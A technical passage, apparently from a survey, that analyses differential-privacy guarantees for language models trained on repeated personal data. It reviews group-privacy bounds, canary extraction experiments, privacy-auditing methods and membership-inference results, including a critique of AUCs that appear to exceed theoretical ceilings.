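The trade-off curve f gives a tighter bound for repeated records. If an event has probability α without a record, it has probability at most 1 − f(α) with that record included. Applying 1 − f to this bound gives the bound for a second copy, and so on. Dong and colleagues proved that applying it k times gives a valid bound for groups of k, and that no better bound holds in general. For a Gaussian guarantee, 1 − f(α) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ), so each application adds another μ inside the outer brackets. A procedure with μ-Gaussian differential privacy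 therefore satisfies kμ-Gaussian differential privacy for k copies. In DP-SGD, the guarantee weakens with k because identical copies have identical gradients, so k of them in one batch can shift the clipped sum by kC, while the noise keeps its standard deviation of σC.

The table gives an upper bound on the probability of recovering each of two secrets with one guess when every copy is in a separate record. The first secret is a phone number whose area code the attacker knows and whose last seven digits are random, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷. The second is a random 100-bit string. The last column uses a Gaussian guarantee whose privacy curve passes through nearly the same (ε, δ) pair as the column before it.

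| secret | copies | ε = 2, δ = 0 | ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone number | 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| phone number | 5 | 0.22% | 3.7% | 0.35% |
| phone number | 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 100-bit string | 1 | 5.8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 100-bit string | 5 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶ | 3.4% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 100-bit string | 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

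"No limit" means a ceiling too close to 100% to matter. At five copies, the full Gaussian curve still gives both secrets good protection, and nearly all of the string's 3.4% ceiling comes from the enlarged delta. At 50 copies, even the string has no provable protection. Under the Gaussian guarantee, the ceiling passes 50% at 11 copies of the phone number and at 23 copies of the string.

For pure differential privacy, Che and colleagues extend their entropy rule to copies by putting kε in place of ε:

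H∞ ≥ kε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

At epsilon = 2, each additional copy of a secret requires another 2.9 bits of randomness to keep the risk from one guess below the same limit. For a limit of 1%, the secret must have 21.1 bits if it appears five times and 151 bits if it appears 50 times. Seven random digits have 23.3 bits, which is enough for five copies but not for six.

The general conversion from a guarantee for one record to a guarantee for k records is loose because it starts from a single (ε, δ) pair. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, computed the group guarantee of DP-SGD directly. When each record enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of copies in a batch follows a binomial distribution. With nine copies and q = 0.01, for example, 91% of batches contain none. At each training step, the attacker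 must then distinguish a Gaussian centred at zero from a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, C, 2C and so on, with binomial weights. A privacy accountant can combine these steps numerically, and the result is exact for an attacker who sees every intermediate model. If batches have a fixed size, each copy also displaces another record, which doubles the possible shift.

Ganesh tried this on a run of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and a target delta of 10⁻⁶. The TensorFlow Privacy library, which used the general conversion, returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more, because the conversion requires the single-record epsilon at a delta so small that rounding errors take over. For a group of nine, the direct calculation gave a finite epsilon close to nine times the single-record value. Epsilon grew nearly in proportion to the group size k, even where epsilon was about 50. The direct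 calculation is an improvement for small groups, but for a group of 50 it still multiplies epsilon by about 50, which makes the guarantee useless.

### The exact limit for k copies

Repeating a text also raises the upper bound on counterfactual memorization, which is how much training on a text increases a model's score on it, on average. For a single copy and a pure replace-one guarantee, the bound is tanh(ε/2). Replacing ε with kε suggests a bound of tanh(kε/2) for k copies, but Che and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reach it when k is two or more.

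Consider two copies at epsilon = 1, and suppose the average score without the text is 0.119. If both copies arrived in a single step with epsilon = 2, the score could rise to 0.881, an increase of 0.762, which is tanh(1). But the algorithm must also satisfy the guarantee on the dataset with just one copy. There the score can be at most e · 0.119 = 0.324. From 0.324, the direct bound would again allow 0.881 for the second copy, but the mirror bound allows only

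1 − e⁻¹ · (1 − 0.324) = 0.751.

The increase is therefore at most 0.632, and no other starting score does better. In general the exact ceiling is

- 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k;
- 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) for odd k.

An algorithm that publishes the number of copies plus suitable random noise attains the exact ceiling. When Che and colleagues ran this algorithm at epsilon = 1, they measured an increase of 0.631 for two copies. With five copies at the same epsilon, the exact ceiling is 0.927, compared with 0.987 from the simpler formula. At epsilon = 2 and 50 copies, both are 1 to more than 20 decimal places, so the difference matters only when there are few copies and epsilon is small.

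### One address in forty emails

The number of copies of a secret depends on the privacy unit. Suppose a company trains on its staff's email, and Alice's home address appears in 40 of the messages. She wrote 25 of them, and five colleagues wrote the other 15. In eight of the messages, the address appears twice, once near the top and once in the signature.

If the developer cuts every message into short training examples, those eight can each contribute two examples, for a total of 48. If the developer packs messages into 1,024-token sequences and keeps threads together, the 40 messages might end up in 15 sequences. Several copies inside one sequence count only once, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of the sequence as a whole. Shuffling the messages before packing could spread the same copies over nearly 40 sequences. The count is 40 if each email is one document, and six if the unit is everything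 one person wrote.

| privacy unit | units containing the address | epsilon for the address if one unit has ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| short training example | 48 | 96 |
| document (one email) | 40 | 80 |
| packed sequence | 15 | 30 |
| user (one sender) | 6 | 12 |
| all text containing the address | 1 | 2 |

Each row describes a different training run. Hiding all of Alice's messages at epsilon = 2 takes much more noise, or much stricter clipping, than hiding one of them. A user-level epsilon of 2 is therefore a far stronger guarantee than an example-level epsilon of 2.

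User-level privacy would fully cover the address if Alice had written all 40 messages, but it doesn't with six senders. If an attacker considers 100,000 addresses equally likely, the direct bound at epsilon = 12 is already above 1. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as a difference between *by whom* a text is written and *about whom*. Differential privacy can hide the contribution of each member of a small group while the model still leaks the fact about Alice that they all mention.

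In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) propose a definition close to the last row of the table. They consider a company that trains a model on its own code and wants to hide its trading algorithms from employees in other teams. The company lists its secrets and marks every file that contains each one. A file may contain several secrets. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the content of one secret, wherever it occurs. For each secret, the company limits the attacker's chance of reconstructing it, given what that chance was beforehand. The definition doesn't hide that a secret exists or which files contain it.

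A secret that recurs often would still need more noise, so the algorithm from Ganesh and colleagues limits how often each secret appears in training. It solves a linear program to give every example a weight, then samples examples according to these weights. In their experiments, this cut the noise by a factor of about eight and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with DP-SGD on the whole dataset. The algorithm requires a list of the examples that contain each secret, but company email, for example, has no index of every message that mentions where Alice lives. Ganesh and colleagues say that defining the secrets and finding these examples is perhaps the hardest part of using their definition.

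Removing duplicate emails doesn't solve this either. The 40 emails share one line but are otherwise different, so a filter that deletes identical emails would keep them all.

### Related records and earlier training

Records can also share information without repeating the same text. Suppose only one email gives Alice's full address, but another says she lives on Mill Lane, a street with 40 houses. There are two valid ways to calculate the protection for her address at epsilon = 2.

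One method is to treat both emails as a group. The baseline is then 1 in 100,000, epsilon is 4, and the attacker's chance of naming the address is at most 0.055%. The other method is to protect only the first email and assume that the attacker has read the second. Epsilon stays at 2, but the baseline rises to 1 in 40 and the ceiling to 18%. Che and colleagues use the second method, with a baseline averaged over possible datasets. If some other email gives the whole address, the baseline is 1 and the guarantee sets no limit.

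The group calculation puts a much lower limit on what an attacker with only the model can achieve, but it requires finding every related record first. Lukas and colleagues note that the groups and their sizes are often unknown in advance, and that assuming the worst case would make the model perform much worse.

Developers often start from a public model and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on private data, so the guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same model. If Alice's address was on a public web page in the pretraining data, the model may already reproduce it, and the fine-tuning guarantee does not limit this, however small its epsilon. If both stages use differential privacy and the same record occurs in both, the epsilons for the two stages add up.

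### Early measurements on GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues tested how much personal information leaks from privately fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and online reviews of health-care providers. The private runs had epsilon = 8 at the level of single records, with delta equal to one over the number of records, a large value by the usual standard.

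In the first attack, they sampled about four million tokens from the model without a prompt and used software to pick out names and other personal details. They discarded details that the original GPT-2 also produced, then counted how many of the rest were in the training data. The figures below are for the 774-million-parameter model.

| training data | recovered without privacy | recovered at ε = 8 |
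|---|---|---|
| court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| health-care reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

In a second attack on the court cases, the attacker saw a sentence with one detail blanked out and had to pick that detail from 100 candidates. The attacker chose correctly 70% of the time without differential privacy and 8% of the time with it, compared with 1% for random guessing. By contrast, differential privacy reduced a membership-inference attack to chance, lowering its AUC from 0.96 to about 0.5.

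In every dataset, leakage rose in proportion to the number of times a detail occurred. At a given number of occurrences, the private models leaked about a tenth as much as the ordinary models. Details that occurred only once, which a record-level guarantee covers directly, sometimes leaked from the ordinary models but never from the private ones.

The remaining 3% may overstate the leakage. On the court cases, only about 3% of the details that the private model generated were in the training data, so most were plausible inventions. A model that has learned to write court cases will generate some real names by chance. Removing whatever the original GPT-2 produced corrects for this only partly, because that model wasn't writing court cases. Here too, there is no comparison with a model fine-tuned without the people in question.

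### Planting contacts 1 to 50 times

Natural repetition is hard to interpret because a name that occurs often may also be common elsewhere. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) controlled repetition directly and reported on four models with one to two billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma 1B.

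The training data combined 75,000 ordinary examples with 800 canaries, each a passage followed by an email address or phone number. Of the canaries, 200 had one copy, 150 had two, 150 had five, 120 had ten, 100 had 20 and 80 had 50, which made 8,450 canary examples in total. The ordinary examples covered news classification, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

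They trained every model in three ways: normally, with each example's gradient clipped but no noise, and with DP-SGD at epsilon = 5 and delta = 10⁻⁵. They repeated each run with three random seeds. Then they prompted each model with the text before each address or number and counted a success if the greedy output contained the target.

| model | training | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
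|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | normal | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| | clipping only | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | normal | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| | clipping only | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | normal | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| | clipping only | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B | normal | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| | clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |

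When the training data contained one copy of the text, normal training led to leaks only from Gemma 2, less than 1% of the time. With two copies, the highest leak rate was 9.1%, again for Gemma 2.

The canaries repeated more often were different from those repeated less often, so some groups could have been easier to memorize. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 on the same 50 canaries at several frequencies. The extraction rate rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Because the canaries were the same at each frequency, the increase came from the number of copies.

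VaultGemma's row shows the mirror image of the pretraining problem. Google trained that model from scratch with DP-SGD, but its guarantee covers only the pretraining data. Normal fine-tuning still made it reproduce nearly half of the contacts that appeared 50 times. (Whether VaultGemma reproduces its pretraining data is a separate dispute.)

Clipping alone delayed extraction in Llama and Gemma 2, but it has no finite epsilon and did not reliably protect text that appeared 50 times. In Gemma 3, the extraction rate for such text rose.

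With DP-SGD, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded (800 canaries, four models and three seeds). Sampling ten random answers per canary also recovered nothing. Further runs at epsilon = 3, 5 and 8, which tested canaries with one, ten and 50 copies, recovered nothing either.

Group privacy explains little of this result. At epsilon = 5 and 50 copies, the group epsilon is 250. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, epsilon = 5 and delta = 10⁻⁵ correspond to a μ of about 1.12. The chance of guessing ten random digits in one try is then at most 0.002% with two copies, 22% with five and practically 100% with ten. The guarantee is therefore strong only at copy counts where the normally trained models leaked little, and it gives no useful limit where they leaked most. From ten copies upward, the protection was observed in the experiment, but no theorem guarantees it against a better attack.

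The small number of trials at 50 copies also limits the conclusion. More than 60% of the 9,600 attempts used five copies or fewer, and only 240 per model used 50. Zero successes in 240 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker could extract about 12 of a company's 1,000 phone numbers if each appeared 50 times. The trials weren't fully independent, because the same 80 canaries recurred in all three runs, and counting each canary once raises the upper limit to 3.7%.

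A third difficulty is that the private models had learned much less. On the sentence task, which has three possible answers, accuracy changed as follows.

| model | normal training | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma did no better than guessing. A model that has learned almost nothing from its fine-tuning data won't reproduce phone numbers from it either, so the fact that VaultGemma reproduced none is weak evidence about privacy at a useful level of performance.

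Gemma 2 provides the best evidence. In the further runs, where Noor and colleagues chose the training settings for each model separately, it scored 79.2% on the sentence task at epsilon = 5, compared with 87.2% without privacy. It also scored 0.962 out of 1 at listing personal details from a text, compared with 0.995, so it could still output such details when they were in its input. Yet it reproduced none of the planted contacts at 50 copies, while the model trained without privacy reproduced 97.5% of them.

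Noor and colleagues also tested whether common privacy scores identify which canaries will be extracted. Among canaries in the training data of the normal and clipped models, a score based on the model's loss separated extracted from unextracted ones with an AUC of 0.69. A recent membership-inference score had an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than chance. Testing extraction directly was therefore much more informative than inferring it from membership.

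### Which experiments could break the bound

Che and colleagues tested the theoretical ceiling on memorization with repeated text. They fine-tuned Pythia 410M with a private version of the Adam optimizer at seven values of epsilon from 0.05 to 16, and planted canaries one, two, four or eight times. This gave 28 combinations with 32 canaries each.

No combination produced measurable memorization. The model's average score changed by at most 0.006, with standard errors between 0.001 and 0.003, and extraction never succeeded. Without clipping or noise, the average score rose by 0.007 with one copy, 0.035 with two, 0.178 with four and 0.552 with eight.

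Most of the 28 results could not have contradicted the theory. At epsilon = 1 and one copy, the ceiling is already 0.46, so a measurement near zero would be unsurprising even if the privacy mechanism were faulty. Che and colleagues therefore counted only combinations whose ceiling was at most 0.2 and more than three standard errors above zero. Eight qualified, all with kε of at most 0.4. The lowest ceiling was 0.025, for one copy at epsilon = 0.05, where the measured increase was −0.006.

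A model trained without any privacy would have failed only two of these eight tests, those with four and eight copies at epsilon = 0.05. The ceilings there were about 0.10 and 0.20, and ordinary training raised the score by 0.178 and 0.552. The other six tests would have shown no violation even if no noise had been added. At one copy, for example, ordinary training raised the score by only 0.007, which is below the ceiling of 0.025.

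## How far real attacks fall below the ceiling

A ceiling computed from epsilon has to hold against the strongest attacker the definition of differential privacy allows. This attacker knows every training record except the disputed one, and can choose both the dataset and the disputed record to make the test as easy as possible. They also see the model after every update and have unlimited computing power. Someone who downloads a language model and wants to know whether a particular email was in the training data usually has none of these advantages. Researchers can measure how much leakage each advantage accounts for by granting some and withholding others.

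### How an audit produces a lower bound

Researchers call such a measurement a privacy audit. In the basic version, the auditor trains many models with a canary and many without it, runs the same attack on all of them, and counts how often the attack classifies the canary as a member in each group. The auditor uses these counts to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates, then solves the two membership bounds for epsilon to get the minimum epsilon consistent with those rates.

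The auditor must allow for chance. Suppose the auditor trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and the attack classifies the canary as a member for 50 of the first group and 2 of the second. The true-positive rate is then 25 times the false-positive rate, which would imply an epsilon of at least 3.2 if delta is negligible. But at 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could be as low as 39.8% and the false-positive rate as high as 7.0%, so the audit supports only a lower bound of 1.7 on epsilon. With 1,000 models in each group and the same rates, the lower bound would be 2.7.

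An auditor who knows the shape of the trade-off curve can get much more out of the same counts. If the curve is Gaussian, rates of 39.8% and 7.0% require a μ of at least

Φ⁻¹(0.398) − Φ⁻¹(0.070) ≈ 1.2,

and at delta = 10⁻⁵ that corresponds to an epsilon of about 5.5. The first calculation gave 1.7 because it had to allow for an algorithm whose leakage is concentrated at exactly the error rates observed. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used the Gaussian approach in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. When the auditor can see every update, each training step also provides a separate observation, so two training runs are enough.

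*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries instead of many models. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then guesses which canaries were included. Under pure differential privacy, the probability of at least a given number of correct guesses is no higher than it would be if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The multi-target theorem of Swanberg and colleagues generalizes this result from membership to secrets with any prior.

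With 1,000 canaries and 600 correct guesses, a one-run audit shows with 95% confidence only that epsilon is at least 0.3. The auditor may also skip unclear cases. If they guess only on the 100 clearest cases and get 95 right, the bound rises to 2.2.

If an audit's lower bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, either the claim is false or the audit was flawed. A bound far below the claimed epsilon is harder to interpret. The model may leak less than the guarantee allows, or the audit may have used a weak attack or too few trials.

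### Removing one advantage at a time

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested DP-SGD against attackers with different powers. The strongest attacker, which could choose the whole dataset and insert its own gradients, extracted about as much information as the theory allows, so nobody can prove a smaller epsilon for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. The attacks became much less effective under realistic restrictions.

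The choice of dataset matters little as long as the attacker sees every update. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues obtained tight estimates on ordinary datasets by inserting only the canary's gradient. The attacker checks how far each noisy sum points in the direction of that gradient. Ordinary examples contribute very little to a well-chosen direction among the millions in a large network, so a specially built dataset would not make the canary much easier to detect.

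**The intermediate models** can be worth a lot or almost nothing. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Nasr, Steinke and colleagues (2025) estimate the leakage of the final model by treating the loss as if it were linear. The record's gradient is then the same at every step, and the final model depends only on the sum of all the updates. Over T steps with sampling fraction q, the record shifts that sum by about qT·C, while the noise accumulates to a standard deviation of √T·σC. The two cases are therefore about

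q · √T / σ

standard deviations apart. For an attacker who sees every step, the approximation used earlier gives q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)). With q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and σ = 4, both formulas give a μ of about 0.25, so hiding the intermediate models gains nothing. At σ = 0.6, μ is 1.7 for the final model and 3.9 for the full sequence. When there is so little noise, an attacker who sees every step can often tell which batches contained the record, and the final sum blurs that information.

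The estimate is a heuristic, and Nasr, Steinke and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which it understates the leakage. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) tried to close the gap more directly in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker plans a sequence of gradients in advance and sees only the final model. When a planned gradient entered every step, hiding the intermediate models did not reduce the leakage. When planned gradients entered only some steps, the measured leakage reached the theoretical limit only with large batches and a loss function designed for the attack. Hiding the intermediate models may well protect ordinary records, but a developer can't subtract a fixed amount from epsilon for doing so.

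People who contribute text can't control gradients directly. They can only write a record and let the training procedure compute its gradient. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed text canaries for this situation, using tokens that appear nowhere else in the data. Each token has its own row of parameters in the model's input table, and text without the token does not pull that row in a different direction, so the canary's trace is easier to find at the end of training.

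Without differential privacy, an attack on these canaries in Qwen2.5-0.5B detected 49.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for earlier canaries. For a model trained with a claimed epsilon of 4, the audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of about 1. The maximum possible AUC is 0.98 at an epsilon of 4 and 0.73 at an epsilon of 1. It is unclear from the audit how much of this gap reflects real protection and how much a better canary would close. Ordinary emails consist of common tokens, so they would probably be harder to detect than these canaries.

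*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers what the attacker knows about the other records. The attacker knows a pool of 2n records and knows that a random half of them formed the training set, but not which half. The paper defines *practical membership privacy* by applying the usual differential privacy inequality to this situation, with probabilities that average over the random choice of the other records as well as the randomness in training.

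Every ε-differentially private algorithm also satisfies the new condition at the same epsilon, but its practical epsilon can be much smaller. For the exponential mechanism, which picks one item from a list and favours items with low loss, Lowy and colleagues found pools of data for which the practical epsilon was 1/75 of the original. An epsilon of 7.5 allows a worst-case attacker to be right up to 99.9% of the time, while the corresponding practical epsilon of 0.1 limits an attacker who knows only the pool to 52.5%.

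This reduction depends on the data. In their simulations, the mechanism chose a central point for a cloud of data points, and the practical epsilon rose as the cloud spread out. Swapping one point for another hardly changes the answer in a tight cloud, but a wide cloud is more likely to contain outliers, whose presence is easier to notice. Someone whose emails resemble everyone else's would benefit more from the attacker's ignorance than someone with unusual emails. The factor of 75 comes from one mechanism on favourable data and can't be assumed to apply to DP-SGD on text.

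The weaker condition can also hold for an algorithm that fails badly against a better-informed attacker. For example, suppose an algorithm outputs "yes" if the training set was a particular half of the pool or that half's complement, and "no" otherwise. Each record is in exactly one of those two sets, so an attacker who knows only the pool learns nothing about any single person from the output. But an attacker who knows all the other training records can work out the last one with certainty when the output is "yes". If the training data is a company's email, a colleague who has read most of it is closer to the second attacker.

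Unlimited computation is the only advantage that an experiment cannot give an attacker. In practice, much of an attack's computation goes into training reference models, which show how well a model would predict a text without having trained on it. Some strong attacks need hundreds of them. For a large language model, each may take as much computation to train as the model under attack, so published attacks often use one reference model or none.

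### Two gaps in a GPT-2 experiment

Swanberg and colleagues tried to separate weakness in the attack from looseness in the bound. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries, using new tokens as Panda and colleagues had. Each canary had one token as its label and one secret token drawn from ten possibilities. In one version, all ten secrets were equally likely. In the second, their probabilities followed the uneven popularity of numerical passwords, and in the third, that of names in Enron emails.

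The attacker had only the final model, the labels and the prior probabilities. For each label, they combined the model's next-token prediction with the prior and guessed the most likely secret. Swanberg and colleagues set delta to 10⁻⁵ and tuned the clipping bound, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each epsilon.

They then replaced GPT-2 with an idealized release in which each secret is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, and the algorithm publishes the sum plus Gaussian noise. The best possible attack on this release is known exactly. Attacking this release is equivalent to attacking DP-SGD with access to every intermediate model when the gradients of all possible canaries are orthogonal.

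The gap between the theoretical bound and the ideal attack shows how loose the bound is. There was almost no gap for equally likely secrets, but one remained for passwords and names, so a tighter bound might be possible for uneven priors, at least for Gaussian noise. The gap between the ideal attack and the attack on GPT-2 shows how much of the permitted leakage the GPT-2 attack failed to exploit. The two attacks performed similarly at epsilon = 1 and epsilon = 100, but the GPT-2 attack did much worse at epsilon = 10 and for uneven priors.

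A calculation from the noise level helps explain why the middle value stands out. If a secret is equally likely to be any of ten candidates and the guarantee is replace-one, the ideal attacker identifies it about 13% of the time at epsilon = 1, 48% at epsilon = 10 and almost always at epsilon = 100. Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. At epsilon = 1, even a poor attack therefore can't do much worse than the best one, and at epsilon = 100 the signal is so strong that a crude attack finds it. The quality of the attack makes a large difference only between these two values.

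Swanberg and colleagues suggest that the second gap arises because their attacker saw only the final weights. GPT-2 may have learned some secrets early in training and lost them in later epochs, while the bound and the ideal attack include leakage from every step. If so, part of the gap is real protection for people outside the company. But the gap could also arise because the attack was poor at extracting information from the final model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

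### AUCs that exceed the ceiling

In the experiments so far, measured leakage stayed at or below the theoretical limit. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, report results that appear to exceed it. They fine-tuned nine open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, including several sizes of Pythia, on six datasets. The privacy unit was a 256-token chunk.

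Their main attack, RMIA, computes the ratio between the model's loss on a text and a reference model's loss on the same text, then compares this ratio with the ratios for other texts. As the reference, they tried both the original Pythia 1B and a "shadow" model, fine-tuned in the same way as the target on a different split of the same data. The table gives the AUCs for Pythia 1B with all parameters fine-tuned.

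| fine-tuning data | shadow model, ε = 8 | shadow model, ε = 0.1 | original Pythia, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| books, also in pretraining data | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| books, held out of pretraining | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| GitHub code, held out | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Enron emails, held out | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| SAMSum dialogues | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

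At epsilon = 0.1 and a small delta, the ceiling on the AUC is 0.525. An AUC of 0.80 would require an epsilon of at least 1.4. Other models have even higher AUCs, such as 0.90 for Pythia 1.4B on German Wikipedia.

The ceiling came from attacks on one record over many training runs, whereas Marek and colleagues attack many records in one model. If the split into members and non-members is random, the limit carries over on average. Take two texts, x and y, of which exactly one is in the training data. Let a be the probability that x scores higher when x is the member, and b the probability that y scores higher when y is the member. Exchanging x and y replaces one record, so a ≤ e^ε · (1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a). Adding the two gives

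(a + b)/2 ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The maximum AUC is 0.525 for a replace-one epsilon of 0.1, and 0.55 if the 0.1 refers to adding or removing a record, so the choice of neighbour relation explains very little of the excess. Delta can't explain it either, because it would have to be about 0.3 to allow an AUC of 0.77. Marek and colleagues don't report delta or the accountant they used.

One possible explanation is that the shadow model gave the attacker information about the split. The argument above assumes that the attacker learns about the split only from the target model, but Marek and colleagues write that their attacker has an "exact understanding of the data split". If the shadow model's training data included the target's non-members, a low loss under the shadow model would indicate that a text is a non-member, even if the target had leaked nothing. This would fit the last column, where the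 attack is close to chance once the original Pythia replaces the shadow model.

But the shadow model would have to be much less private than the target. If both have an epsilon of 0.1 and train on complementary halves, the two guarantees together still limit the AUC to 0.55, or 0.60 under add/remove. The contrast between the columns isn't conclusive, because a shadow model can also help legitimately. Fine-tuning changes the loss on every text in the dataset, and comparing two fine-tuned models cancels much of this shared change, making a weak membership signal easier to see.

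The way the texts were split into members and non-members could matter too. Marek and colleagues joined all the texts in a dataset and cut the result into chunks. If they then assigned whole books to one side of the split, all the chunks of a book would be members or non-members together, and the guarantee for a single chunk doesn't cover the group. For a book of a dozen chunks, or about 3,000 tokens, the group epsilon would be 1.2 and the AUC ceiling 0.77. Most books are far longer, so their ceilings would be higher. The members and non-members might also differ in subject or style, as the hospital patients do in the example from Humphries and colleagues.

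Small samples are a less likely cause. With n members and n non-members, an AUC from random guessing has a standard error of roughly 1/√(6n), so a result of 0.77 would be within two standard errors of the ceiling only if n were about 11 or less. Marek and colleagues don't report n, but none of their shadow-model AUCs at epsilon = 0.1 is below 0.50 for any of the nine models, which is also evidence against pure chance. They report the best AUC from a search over attack settings, which raises the figures somewhat, but hardly by 0.25.

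The noise or the accounting could also contain an error. For three of the six datasets in the table, the AUC is slightly higher at epsilon = 0.1 than at epsilon = 8, although epsilon = 0.1 should add far more noise. A test with canaries, which uses no shadow model, shows a similar reversal. For full fine-tuning on the four datasets that resemble the pretraining data, the average exposure of random canaries was 1.56 at epsilon = 8 and 3.74 at epsilon = 0.1, where chance gives 1.44. The canary result is only a hint of an error, because about 1% of the records carried a canary built from the same ten tokens, so the limit for a single record does not apply directly.

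Whatever the cause, the models trained at epsilon = 0.1 seem to have learned little. Full fine-tuning raised Pythia 1B's loss from 3.011 to 3.028 on held-out books and from 1.539 to 1.577 on GitHub code. It would be strange if an attack could so clearly identify the training texts of a model that got worse at predicting this kind of text.

At epsilon = 8, the AUC was 0.98 when only the last layer of Pythia 1B was fine-tuned on SAMSum. This is also surprising, because a Gaussian curve with delta = 10⁻⁵ puts the limit at about 0.88 for two records with unrelated gradients, although the published epsilon alone would allow 0.9997.

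To narrow down the explanations, one could run the same attack, with the same shadow model and the same lists of members and non-members, against a model trained on neither list. If the AUC stayed near 0.77, the target model could not be the source of the leak. Without this control, these figures don't show that training with a true epsilon of 0.1 leaks this much. They also give little support to Marek and colleagues' recommendation that developers keep epsilon below 0.1, since an epsilon that small should already have ruled out these AUCs.

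Other findings by Marek and colleagues are compatible with the theory. Against LoRA, which trained about a million added parameters, the shadow-model attack reached AUCs of 0.52 or 0.53 at epsilon = 0.1 on the data that resembled the pretraining text. When the attack used the original Pythia as the reference, the average AUC over all fine-tuning methods at epsilon = 8 was 0.55 on such data and 0.51 on the dialogues and German text. Marek and colleagues conclude that private data is more exposed when it resembles the pretraining data. The difference is small in the attack with the Pythia reference, which is more realistic, but two models with the same epsilon can leak different amounts.

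### Attacks that fail without differential privacy

An AUC near 0.5 against a model trained with differential privacy is little evidence that the noise protected it, because the same attack may also fail against a model trained without noise. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M with LoRA and no added noise, then attacked it using Pythia 1B as the reference model. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets. At epsilon = 8, it was as high as 0.56. They chose the training settings separately for each epsilon, so the models without privacy may have had lower AUCs because they trained more lightly.

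Membership inference is harder still for pretraining data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text without differential privacy, along with many reference models of the same kind for the attack. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, probably because each text is a tiny part of a huge dataset and the model trains on it only once or a few times.

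This limits what an attack on a model pretrained with DP-SGD can show. An AUC of 0.52 might reflect the noise in DP-SGD, the size of the dataset, the small number of passes over it or a weak attack. The minimum check is to run the same attack on a model that was trained on the same data without differential privacy and performs similarly on new text. The experiments with planted contacts by Noor and colleagues come closer to this check, because the models trained without differential privacy did reproduce the contacts that were repeated often.

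Passing that check doesn't make an attack the best one against a noisy model. Swanberg and colleagues found this with their attack on census counts, which recovered every value in the target column and matched the theoretical bound when there was no noise. At epsilon = 3, it did no better than guessing from the prior once it had to recover more than five columns. The attack searches for a table that fits the published counts, which is very effective when the counts are exact, but when they are noisy it also fits the noise. An attack designed for private models would have to weigh the noisy counts against what the attacker already knows, and Swanberg and colleagues call for more work on such attacks.

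## VaultGemma: zero memorization and 7.6 percent

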